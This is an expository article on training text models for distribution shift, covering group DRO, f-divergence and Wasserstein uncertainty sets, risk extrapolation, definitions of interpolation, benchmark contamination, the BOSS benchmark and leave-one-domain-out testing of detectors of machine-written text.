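# Generating hard examples from unseen domains for text models

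## Domains, distribution shift and training for the worst case

Text models perform best on text similar to their training data. One way to prepare a model for other kinds of text is to have a program, often another trained model, write or alter text until it differs from the training data and the model handles it poorly. The model then trains on that text. Researchers who build these programs take their terms from the study of distribution shift, which is the change in data between training and use, and much of their method from robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case.

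*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) illustrates the problem with a machine translation of a made-up sentence in the style of an internet comment. The sentence begins "#nlproc is actualy" (a hashtag for natural language processing, then a misspelling) and ends "hARD tbh" ("tbh" is short for "to be honest"), with a half-masked swear word in between. In May 2018, Google Translate's French translation meant roughly that the hashtag was "in the process of" something hard, and it rendered "tbh" as the meaningless "hb".

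Michel also measured the effect. He trained an English-to-French system on about two million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and news commentary, and scored it with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The system scored 33.5 on news and 21.8 on comments from the discussion site Reddit. Scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable, since one set may be harder to translate. But further training on about 36,000 translated Reddit samples raised the score on the same comments to 29.7, so a good part of the gap came from the training data. Larger models have not removed the problem. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) covers more than twenty systems, including general-purpose language models, and still lists slang and newly coined words as things that even the large ones may get wrong.

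### Ordinary training and its assumption

A task, in the formal sense, has three parts: a set of possible inputs x, a set of possible outputs y, and a probability distribution p over pairs of the two. In sentiment classification x is a review, y is "positive" or "negative", and p fixes how often each pairing of text and label turns up. A loss function ℓ(x, y; θ) measures how far the prediction of a model with parameters θ falls from the correct output. The ideal model has the lowest expected loss under p. Nobody can compute that expectation, because nobody has p itself, only a sample of n examples from it. Ordinary training therefore lowers the average loss over the sample:

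(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Its usual guarantees apply to new examples from the same distribution p, but not to data from another distribution q.

A domain is a source or kind of data with its own distribution, such as news reports or Reddit comments. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with the kinds of shift that occur in practice, treats the training data as a mixture of domains and the test data as a different mixture. Researchers decide how finely to divide the data into domains. In the WILDS dataset of Amazon product reviews, each of the 2,586 reviewers is a domain, while the dataset of online comments has sixteen domains, defined by demographic group.

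### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift, broadly defined, is any difference between p and q. Michel points out that this definition is too broad to be useful because it includes the case where every positive review becomes negative and every negative review becomes positive, and no model could work both before and after that change. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what stays fixed. In the table, p(y ∣ x) is the probability of an output given an input, and the weights αₖ and βₖ are the shares of each domain.

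| Shift | Distribution in training | Distribution in use |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) p(y ∣ x) | q(x) p(y ∣ x) |
| Label | p(x ∣ y) p(y) | p(x ∣ y) q(y) |
| Concept | p(x) p(y ∣ x) | p(x) q(y ∣ x) |
| Sub-population | Σₖ αₖ pₖ(x, y) | Σₖ βₖ pₖ(x, y) |

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentiment classifier trained on experts' film reviews and then applied to long reviews by laymen. The wording and length differ, but the correct sentiment label for a given review does not change.

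Label shift changes how common each class is, but not what the examples within each class look like. Suppose a toxic-comment filter is trained on a collection in which half the comments are toxic, then used on a forum where only one in fifty is. Its predictions will still reflect the higher rate of toxic comments in the training data, so it will flag harmless ones.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same text. Michel's example is the word "queer", which some people use as an insult and many of the people it targeted have reclaimed. The same sentence could need different labels on two forums, and even human annotators find it hard to choose without knowing who is speaking.

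In sub-population shift, the training data and the data the model meets in use contain the same groups in different proportions. For example, a dataset may contain mostly American English and a little British English, perhaps without its makers having noticed, and a British newspaper may then use a model trained on it.

Real cases rarely fit just one row of the table. Reddit comments differ from news in spelling, vocabulary, subject and what counts as a good translation. Koh and colleagues include mixed settings in WILDS because a domain may appear in the training data, but so rarely that it is nearly new.

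### Training for the worst case

ERM asks how a model does on average under one distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces that distribution with a whole family of them, the uncertainty set Q, and judges the model by the member on which it does worst:

min over θ of [ max over q in Q of E_q ℓ(x, y; θ) ]

Here E_q is the expected loss when the data comes from q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The approach is attractive because it guarantees that the model's loss under any distribution in Q is no higher than its worst-case loss.

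The guarantee is only as useful as the choice of Q. Michel requires that Q cover the distributions the model will face and that a single model be able to do well on all of Q. These requirements conflict. A larger family covers more of the distributions the model may face, but it also includes some that no model could handle, and training effort is wasted on those.

A small calculation shows how the two objectives part ways. Take a model whose training data is 90% news, with a loss of 0.2, and 10% reviews, with a loss of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If Q contains every mixture of news and reviews, the worst member is all reviews, with a loss of 0.8. Now suppose two changes to the model are possible:

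| Model | News loss | Review loss | Average (ERM) | Worst case (DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Change A: better on news | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Change B: better on reviews | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.265 | 0.40 |

Change A improves the ERM objective, but change B does not, because it slightly raises the average loss even though it halves the loss on reviews. Under DRO, only B counts as an improvement. Either choice can be reasonable, but A is better if the model will keep seeing nine news reports for every review.

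In **group DRO**, the version used in this example, the practitioner sorts the training data into known groups and lets Q be every mixture of them. The expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the groups' losses, so no mixture has a higher loss than the worst group, and the practitioner only needs to take the maximum over the groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to MultiNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often created contradictions by adding words such as "never", so a model could learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The researchers divided the data into six groups, one for each of the three labels with and without negation words. The smallest group,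 in which a sentence with a negation does follow from the other sentence, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

At first, group DRO barely improved accuracy on the worst group, which was 66.4% against 65.7% for ERM. The language model was large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in all six groups and the worst-case objective had little left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the model could fit everything, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% under group DRO and 66.0% under ERM, while average accuracy was 81.4% against 82.8%. The gain is worth the small drop in average accuracy, but it depends on knowing in advance which groups to form. It also depends on clean labels. A group full of wrong labels keeps a high loss whatever the model learns, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes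 how the model may then overfit badly to the noise.

**f-divergence balls** do without named groups. Here Q contains every distribution within a chosen radius r of the training distribution p, and the measure of difference is

D(q, p) = E_p f( q(x, y) / p(x, y) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio q/p records how much more or less common an example has become, and f sets the price of the change. Choosing f(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. In the example above, if every news report has a loss of 0.2 and every review 0.8, raising the share of reviews from 10% to 30% costs a KL divergence of about 0.15 and brings the expected loss to 0.38. Only a radius of 2.3 or more admits the all-review distribution. So r works as a dial between the average and the worst case. Both divergences become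 infinite as soon as q gives any probability to something that p rules out. Since p in practice is a finite list of training examples, every q in such a ball is that same list with new weights, which permits interpolation among the data at hand and no extrapolation beyond it.

**Wasserstein balls** let the data itself move. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan fixes how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one pile into the other:

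W(p, q) = min over plans of E[ d(z, z′) ]

where d(z, z′) is the distance between an original example z and its destination z′. Suppose d counts changed characters. A radius of 1 then permits one altered character per example on average, or ten in every tenth example, and the altered examples may be ones that no dataset contains. The catch for text lies in d. Deleting "not" from "not bad" is a tiny edit that turns praise into complaint, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly a word with its original. Michel notes that language has no standard measure of distance in meaning, and that Wasserstein sets are popular mainly where the inputs are real numbers, as in images. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, make a related point: text comes in discrete units, so the slight numerical nudges that fool an image classifier do not translate directly into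 meaningful changes of wording.

These two kinds of ball remain the standard choices, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) introduces them as the canonical examples. Michel considers them too pessimistic because they tend to include distributions that are exceedingly difficult to learn or that resemble no real shift. Inside a KL ball, for instance, the worst q puts extra weight on the examples with the highest loss, whether they are mislabelled reviews or correctly labelled but unusual ones. His alternative, parametric DRO (P-DRO), uses a second model to supply the bad distribution.

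### Domains with no data at all

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation both concern a new domain, but they differ in what the model may see of it during training. In domain adaptation, the target domain is known and some data from it is available, often unlabelled text. In domain generalisation, the model learns from one or more source domains and is then tested on a domain from which it has seen no data, even unlabelled. Michel's translation system scored 21.8 on Reddit comments without adaptation and 29.7 after adaptation with labelled data. Wang and colleagues place most work on the robustness of language models to natural shifts closer to generalisation, since the test data is supposed to be unavailable during training.

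Without data from the target domain, each method has to guess what will carry over from the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that these methods are also hard to tune, because tuning normally relies on a held-out sample that resembles the test data, and here there is none. Some earlier papers did not describe how they had chosen their settings, so they may have used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned nine algorithms, including group DRO, with the same procedure on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on the held-out style, against 84.5% for the best previously published result. Teterwak and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, later raised the ERM baseline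 by more than 5% on five image datasets, largely through better choices of training length, starting weights and regularisation.

A claim to have improved results on unseen domains means little unless the comparison is with well-tuned ordinary training. But Koh and colleagues found that ordinary training did substantially worse outside its training distribution than inside it on all ten WILDS datasets, including the Amazon reviews and online comments. The gap remained even with existing methods for handling shift.

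## Simulating shifts inside the training data and anticipating domains outside it

Group DRO can prepare a model for any mixture of its training groups, but it cannot give extra weight to a group with no examples. Michel makes this distinction in the conclusion of his thesis, where he describes his own work as mostly "interpolative", meaning that it assumes training data diverse enough to simulate the shifts the model may face later. The benchmarks for his robust models fit that assumption because they all involve sub-population shift. In the harder case, where the assumption fails, he writes that researchers may have to "extrapolate and guess at what unseen domains might look like". He considers this case under-explored, especially for language, and suggests that the adversary from P-DRO might generate the missing examples.

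Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) note in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that interpolation and extrapolation have no single agreed meaning in machine learning. The same shift can be interpolation under one definition and extrapolation under another. The definition closest to Michel's distinction depends on the support of the training distribution, the set of examples to which it gives nonzero probability.

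### What reweighting can reach

Reweighting turns the training distribution p into a new distribution q by multiplying the probability of each example z by a weight:

q(z) = w(z) p(z)

Suppose the training data is 90% news, 10% reviews and 0% legal text. Weighting the reviews by 6 and the news by 4/9 gives 60% reviews and 40% news, but no weight can increase the share of legal text because that share is zero. The standard correction for covariate shift fails for the same reason. It weights each training input by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its probability in the target domain to its probability in the training domain. For a contract, p(x) is zero and there is no training example to weight.

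A KL ball around p excludes legal text for the same reason. In KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) ), any legal text in q makes the divergence infinite, because p(z) is zero there. A ball defined with the reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), could contain legal text. If q is 90% the old data and 10% legal text, KL(p‖q) is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105.

Total variation, another f-divergence, is half the sum of the absolute differences between q and p, and for the same q it is only 0.1. Michel's definition of f-divergences excludes such cases by requiring q to be zero wherever p is zero. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) likewise restricts q to the support of the finite sample. Conditional value at risk, which comes from finance, also stays inside the support. It is the average loss on the worst-off fraction α of the data, so q can give no example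 more than 1/α times its original probability. With α = 0.1, q can raise a probability at most tenfold, so legal text, which starts at zero, stays at zero.

Without the extra condition, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 would let the worst-case distribution put 10% of its probability on any input. That input would be whatever the model handles worst, which could well be gibberish. So a method that goes outside the support of the training data also needs a limit on how far it goes.

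A Wasserstein ball limits both how much of the data can move and how far. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) points out that the ball includes distributions with a different support from the training data, which allows, "in a sense", robustness to unseen data. Moving a share s of the data over a distance d uses s × d of the radius. If distance is measured in changed characters, and turning a news paragraph into a contract clause takes 200 changes, a ball of radius 1 admits distributions with up to 0.5% contract clauses. The same radius also allows one typing error in every paragraph, and the worst case will use whichever change raises the loss more. The ball can therefore contain text from a new domain without training focusing on it. Sinha and colleagues designed their method for small perturbations of images,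 and they note that the worst-case problem is intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary radius.

Robust training that stays inside the support of the training data may not change the classifier. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) describes an earlier finding that robust training with f-divergences produced the same classifiers as ordinary ERM. The reason is easiest to see when the loss counts mistakes. The worst reweighting moves weight from the examples the model gets right to those it gets wrong, so the model with the fewest mistakes on the original data also does best in the worst case. Group DRO avoids this because all the examples in a named group must gain or lose weight together, so the groups add real information.

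### Single sentences and whole domains

The support test gives a clear answer for legal text in the example because the example sets its probability to zero. The answer is less clear for real data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the sentences in any dataset, so almost every new sentence, including those in tomorrow's news reports, is absent from the training sample. If the test used the sample itself, nearly all use of a text model would count as extrapolation.

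Using the true distribution behind the sample has the opposite problem. Nobody knows that distribution, and it may give a tiny probability to almost any kind of text, since a news report can quote a contract. If legal text has a true share of one in a million, raising it to 10% gives a KL divergence of about 1.06. This is finite, so a large enough ball would contain the new distribution. But a training set of 200,000 examples would contain no legal text about 82% of the time. In those cases the shift is still interpolation in theory, but the practitioner has no legal examples to reweight.

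For this reason the test is more useful for domains than for sentences. A practical version is to ask whether someone could assemble a fair sample of the new domain by selecting and repeating training examples. This is possible, at least roughly, for a newspaper that starts to print more sport, but not for contracts if the training data has none.

Whether a domain counts as unseen depends on how finely people divide the data into domains and on which training they count. For example, a classifier trained only on news may start from a language model that was already trained on contracts.

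### Negative weights on domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues adopt a definition of interpolation over whole domains. If the training domains have distributions p₁, p₂ and so on, an interpolation is any mixture Σ λₑ pₑ whose weights λₑ are nonnegative and sum to one. The set of all such mixtures is the uncertainty set of group DRO. Extrapolation can then mean allowing weights below zero or above one.

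Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, take this step. The risk of a model on a domain is its expected loss there. Their method, minimax risk extrapolation, still requires the weights to add up to one but lets each of them fall to a chosen minimum λ_min, which may be negative. With m training domains and risks Rₑ, the worst case is

(1 − m λ_min) · max Rₑ + λ_min · Σ Rₑ

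Take two domains with risks of 1 and 2, and let λ_min be −0.5. The worst case puts weight −0.5 on the easier domain and 1.5 on the harder one, which gives −0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 2.5. Under group DRO the worst case would be 2. The difference can reverse the choice between two models:

| Model | Risk on domain 1 | Risk on domain 2 | Group DRO | Risk extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
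| B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Risk extrapolation ranks model B above model A, even though B is worse on both domains. The argument for B is that its risk is the same on both domains, so it may not change much if the difference between them grows. Model A seems to rely on something that holds better in domain 1 than in domain 2, and that could hold even less well in a third domain.

The weights also describe a change in the data. Suppose two forums differ only in their use of slang, which appears in 10% of comments on one and 30% on the other. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 then describe a forum with slang in −0.5 × 10% + 1.5 × 30% = 40% of comments. If the original shares were 10% and 90%, the same weights would give 130%, and comments without slang would have a probability of −30%, which is impossible in a real dataset. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may produce such "quasiprobability"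 distributions, though training can still lower the weighted risk.

Risk extrapolation can thus exaggerate a difference between training domains, but it cannot create a new one. If neither forum contains legal text, the share of legal text in the extrapolated mixture is −0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 0 = 0. Under the support test, a shift to 40% slang is still interpolation, because reweighting individual comments could produce it. It is extrapolation only if the weights apply to whole forums.

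The method has one striking result, on a version of the MNIST digit images in which each digit is red or green and the model must tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. Label noise limits a model that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. Colour predicts the label better in training, where a green digit belongs to the higher class 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, but in the test domain the figure is 10%. Combining the two training domains to reach 10% requires weights of 8 and −7, respectively. The test domain is therefore on the line through the training domains, but far outside the range that any mixture of them can reach.

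ERM reached 17.1% accuracy in the test domain and group DRO 22.3%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. Minimax risk extrapolation reached 66.1%, and a variant that penalises the variance of the risks across domains reached 68.7%. Krueger and colleagues note that some of these accuracies came from tuning on the test set. When they ran the variance version in the benchmark suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, choosing settings using only data from the training domains, the advantage disappeared. Averaged over the choice of test domain, it scored 52.1% on the coloured digits against 52.0% for ERM, and 85.8% against 85.7% on PACS. One likely reason for the change on the digits is that colour still predicts the label in the validation data, so tuning on that data favours models that use colour.

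### The convex hull of the inputs

A third meaning comes from geometry and concerns single inputs instead of distributions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region. For numbers, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a prediction as interpolation if the new input is inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation if it is outside.

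In high dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, about 2^(d/2)/d training points are needed to enclose a new one when d is large. For d = 100, this is roughly 11 trillion. They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large photo collection. They described each image by 512 numbers from a trained network, picked some of these at random, and checked how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. They conclude that current models extrapolate almost all the time and that extrapolation, in this sense, is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform.

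Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes the choice of coordinates. He trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and then compressed the 128 values in their last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight, or even four, were enough to preserve classification accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the training hull. He also found that a test image's distance to the nearest training examples predicted accuracy better than whether it lay inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) takes a position between these two, placing all test images outside the training hull but describing the extrapolation as limited in extent.

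Resolving this dispute wouldn't settle Michel's question, because the test images in these experiments come from the same collections as the training images, not from a new domain. A news model given another report from the same newspaper would count as extrapolating under the hull definition in high dimensions, even though its training data represents that newspaper well.

The two definitions also disagree when a domain lies inside the hull but reweighting the training data cannot produce it. Suppose each text has two coordinates, length and formality, and the training data consists of short, casual reviews and long, formal news reports. Product manuals of medium length and formality would lie between them, inside the hull, even if the training data contains no manuals. Reweighting cannot produce a manual, because it only changes how often existing texts appear. Balestriero and colleagues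 themselves call for geometric definitions that match generalisation better.

### Four cases

Whether a kind of change that a text model may face is reachable depends on which of the three meanings is used. In this table, "reachable" means that the method could represent the change using its training data.

| Change | Reweighting examples | Risk extrapolation | Convex hull of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
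| New mix: reviews rise from 10% to 60% | Reachable | Reachable without negative weights | Most new texts outside, as before the change |
| Heavier slang: 40% of comments, against 10% and 30% in two training forums | Reachable for known slang | Reachable for known slang, with weights −0.5 and 1.5 | Depends on the features |
| Absent genre: contracts | Not reachable | Not reachable | Some contracts may lie inside |
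| Absent class: "neutral" reviews, when training has only "positive" and "negative" | Not reachable | Not reachable | Neutral texts may lie inside |

Slang is the hardest case to classify because an apparent change in word frequency may also involve new words. If the new comments use familiar slang more often, the practitioner can give extra weight to training comments that contain it. This is impossible for words coined after the data was collected, because no training comments contain them. Much of what people call a new domain probably combines both kinds of change. Reddit comments, for example, share many words with news reports but also contain words that the reports never use.

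A class missing from the training data poses a different problem from a missing genre. The texts may be familiar, but any pair of a text and the label "neutral" has probability zero, and a two-way classifier cannot output that label. The hull definition does not cover this problem because it does not include labels.

A Wasserstein ball can reach beyond the support of the training data and still exclude some shifts within it. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) sets an infinite cost on moving an example from one label to another. This keeps a changed image from acquiring the wrong label, but it also fixes the proportion of each class. The ball can therefore include images unlike any in the training data while excluding a simple rise in the share of one class, which reweighting handles easily.

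### The case for guessing

The main argument for extrapolation is practical, since adaptation would need data that does not yet exist. Volpi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must identify the objects in each part of an image. Every combination of task, robot, environment and camera produces a different domain, and people can identify these domains only after training and deploying the model. Language has the same problem because it changes over time. Michel suggests that a model of how word meanings have changed could predict their next changes, and that practitioners could use those predictions to augment the training data.

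Krueger and colleagues add a geometric argument that applies the hull to domains instead of inputs. Domains can differ in many ways, including topic, spelling, tone and audience, but mixtures of five training domains vary in at most four independent directions, however long the texts are. A new domain will therefore tend to fall outside these mixtures. The argument is even stronger with one source domain, as in the work of Volpi and colleagues, because mixing then produces nothing new.

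Without assumptions, however, no method can guarantee good results on an unseen domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the task impossible in general, and Krueger and colleagues agree. For example, every comment on a new forum might contain an unfamiliar word that is praise in one possible version of the forum and an insult in another, so that every comment has the opposite label. The training data fits both versions equally well, so a training method must produce the same classifier in either case. If that classifier is right about 80% of the comments in one version, it is right about 20% in the other, and no method can guarantee more than 50% accuracy in both versions. More data from the old domains or a larger model would not help unless something in the old data bears on the meaning of the new word.

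Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a more specific result for mixtures of domains, in a setting where a learner repeatedly chooses a model, meets a new mixture and updates the model. They compare the learner's total loss with that of the best single model in hindsight. Allowing the mixtures to have negative weights makes finding good models exponentially harder computationally, but doesn't require much more data. Without further assumptions, no method has a better worst-case result for either kind of mixture than ERM or a version of it with added noise. The proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so it doesn't rule out a better method for them, but it makes the strong results of well-tuned ERM less surprising.

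Extrapolation methods rely on assumptions, which their designers state. Volpi and colleagues assume that a realistic shift preserves the label and keeps the image close to the original in the features computed by the network's last hidden layer. For example, adding colour to a greyscale image changes many pixels but not the object. Krueger and colleagues assume that future shifts will resemble the differences among the training domains, though possibly larger. Causal methods assume that the process producing the label from its causes stays the same while other things change. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves similarly conditional error bounds for functions of very many numerical inputs outside the region that supplied the data, provided the function belongs to a specified class. Its criterion requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on each input.

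I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it moves the difficulty to the assumption.

 

Each assumption can be false for the unseen domain. Risk extrapolation, for example, does poorly when some domains are noisier than others, because it can equalise the risks only by making the model worse on the clean ones. Using a generator to rewrite a review in the style of a contract assumes that the original label still applies.

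Researchers cannot check such an assumption on a domain before seeing data from it, so they can only hold out domains they already have and test the assumption on those. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that a single, deliberately difficult held-out domain is a poor basis for comparing methods, and point instead to the averages over several held-out domains that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported.

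## Whether any domain is still unseen for models trained on the web

Most text classifiers now start from a language model trained on a large part of the public web. A genre missing from the classifier's own training data may therefore have been in the language model's. Researchers use "unseen" in three senses.

### Three senses of "unseen"

A domain may be unseen in the sense that it is absent from fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns a task from labelled examples. This sense is the easiest to check, because practitioners have the fine-tuning data and can go through its sources. Even so, related texts can end up in both the training and test data. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection in which one essay may appear in several versions, such as a human original and a version polished by a language model. A random split can put the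 original in the training data and the polished version in the test data, so the paper also reports results for a stricter split that keeps all versions of an essay together.

Even if a model has not been fine-tuned for a task, someone may have tuned its prompt on examples. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how automatic prompt optimisers accumulate narrow rules, such as counting tomatoes as vegetables, that help on the tuning data but generalise poorly.

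A domain may also be absent from pretraining, but this often cannot be checked because developers do not publish the data. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* that this makes it hard even to define an out-of-distribution example for a large language model. Searching an open corpus can find exact copies of a test item, but it will miss paraphrases and translations. Showing that a whole genre is missing is harder still. Some private text, such as a hospital's internal notes, may be unseen, though published case reports resemble it.

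Finally, the text may not yet have existed when training ended. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, call this shift over time the only confirmed one for large language models. Checking for it requires only reliable dates for the end of data collection and the creation of the test text. When ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, researchers tested it on later datasets, including one of reviews from the online shop Flipkart. A late date rules out memorised test items, but it doesn't make product reviews from 2022 a new domain, because the model had already seen many earlier product reviews. The same reviews may also be in the training data of every later model, so the check may not hold for those models.

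### What contamination does to a test

Contamination means that test material is in the training data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were on the web with their answers. A model that has memorized all 200 and gets 60% of the other 800 right scores 200 + 480 = 680, or 68%. A second model that has seen none of the questions and scores 65% looks worse, although it is five points better on new questions. Correcting for this requires knowing which 200 questions leaked.

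Familiarity with a genre differs from having seen the test answers. If the pretraining data contained contracts but no labelled contract questions, the model's situation is close to domain adaptation with unlabelled data, except that nobody planned it. A law firm that uses the model will benefit from that familiarity too, whereas remembered answers help only on the test. A web-trained model's benchmark score can reflect both effects, and Yuan and colleagues warn that it is then impossible to tell how much of the score comes from memory and how much from generalisation.

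### BOSS, a benchmark from 2023

Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark of twenty datasets, because they considered earlier tests too easy. It covers five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three for testing. For sentiment analysis, they chose Amazon reviews as the training set because it is large and varied, spanning 29 kinds of product. They allowed at most one test set from each source of text. To measure how far apart the datasets were, they used SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and compared the average for each dataset. They also trained T5-large on the Amazon reviews and favored the datasets on which it lost the most accuracy.

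T5-large scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews, 75.2% on SST (film reviews), 49.9% on SemEval (tweets) and 47.4% on DynaSent, a set of deliberately difficult sentences. It scored 92.7% on IMDb, another set of film reviews often used in earlier work, but IMDb is easier because it has no neutral class.

Distance and difficulty were only weakly related. On the SimCSE scale, where identical datasets score 100, DynaSent is closer to the Amazon reviews (57) than IMDb is (37), yet accuracy on DynaSent was about half that on IMDb. Part of DynaSent comes from people who wrote sentences to fool a model, so the 44-point drop reflects both the new domain and the deliberately difficult writing. Choosing test sets by the size of the drop also guarantees large drops. BOSS can therefore compare methods on hard shifts, but it can't estimate how much accuracy a model would lose on a typical new domain.

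Yuan and colleagues then compared small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones. The table shows some of their results for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose prompt included a few examples from the training dataset. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for question answering, where they are F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Test set | Fine-tuned small model | Prompted text-davinci-003 |
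|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (training dataset) | 90.9 | 84.6 |
| Sentiment | DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Inference between sentences | MNLI (training dataset) | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| Inference between sentences | ContractNLI (contracts) | 37.1 | 55.3 |
| Inference between sentences | WANLI (written with GPT-3) | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (training dataset) | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| Question answering | SearchQA | 37.5 | 69.6 |
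| Question answering | NewsQA | 63.8 | 54.8 |

The fine-tuned models won on all five training datasets. For unfamiliar data, Yuan and colleagues recommend large models with examples in the prompt, but the advantage is small. Text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned models on nine of the fifteen test sets from other sources, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted the same way, beat them on seven. Some individual scores are also hard to interpret. LLaMA-7B, a smaller model given no examples, did no better than guessing on MNLI but scored 68.2% on ContractNLI, probably because one label dominates that dataset.

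Special training methods did little for the small models. The best of the five that Yuan and colleagues tried was FreeLB, which perturbs the numbers that represent the words during training. It raised accuracy on DynaSent from 47.4% to 47.9%. Models that scored better on their training dataset also did not always do better on other data. As toxicity classifiers improved on comments from the platform Civil Comments, they got worse on AdvCivil, a set of comments from the same source that an automatic attack had altered. The classifiers may have relied more and more on superficial cues that the attack removed.

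BOSS has become less informative because all its datasets were public by the middle of 2023, so a current model may have been trained on the questions and the answers. Yuan and colleagues had already asked for new datasets independent of the pretraining data. Detecting machine-written text comes close to providing such datasets, because new language models keep producing text that no earlier detector can have been trained on.

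### Leaving one domain out

Studies of detectors usually hold out one domain at a time. With datasets D₁ to D_K, the procedure trains K classifiers, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each on the dataset that it did not see:

scoreᵢ = metric( classifier trained on all datasets except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ )

Like leave-one-domain-out testing, ordinary cross-validation trains several classifiers and tests each on data held back from it, but it shuffles the examples first. If the domains are news, reviews, essays and stories, every test portion then contains some news, and the training data contains other news from the same newspapers. Leave-one-domain-out testing instead keeps all the news out of one classifier's training data. If a classifier scores 95% under cross-validation and 75% on the held-out domains, much of the higher score probably depended on training with examples from each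 source.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the procedure from domain generalisation to classifiers that flag malicious prompts. It treats each dataset as a domain and compares the result with that of holding out a whole category of attack. The two results can differ because datasets of the same kind of attack may come from people who phrase things differently.

### Detectors of machine-written text

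*MAGE* (2023) collected human writing from ten datasets, including news reports, restaurant reviews, stories and scientific abstracts, and had 27 language models from seven families write matching texts. Its best detector was a fine-tuned version of Longformer, a language model from 2020, so the pretraining data almost certainly contained no text by the 27 generators. When one family was held out of fine-tuning, its text was therefore almost certainly new to the detector. A held-out genre is less clearly unseen, because Longformer may well have learned from news reports and reviews during pretraining.

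The genres nevertheless caused more trouble. The table gives the share of each kind of text that the detector labelled correctly.

| Training data | Human texts | Machine texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains and model families | 82.8% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| One model family held out | 83.3% | 89.9% | 86.6% |
| One domain held out | 38.1% | 98.8% | 68.4% |

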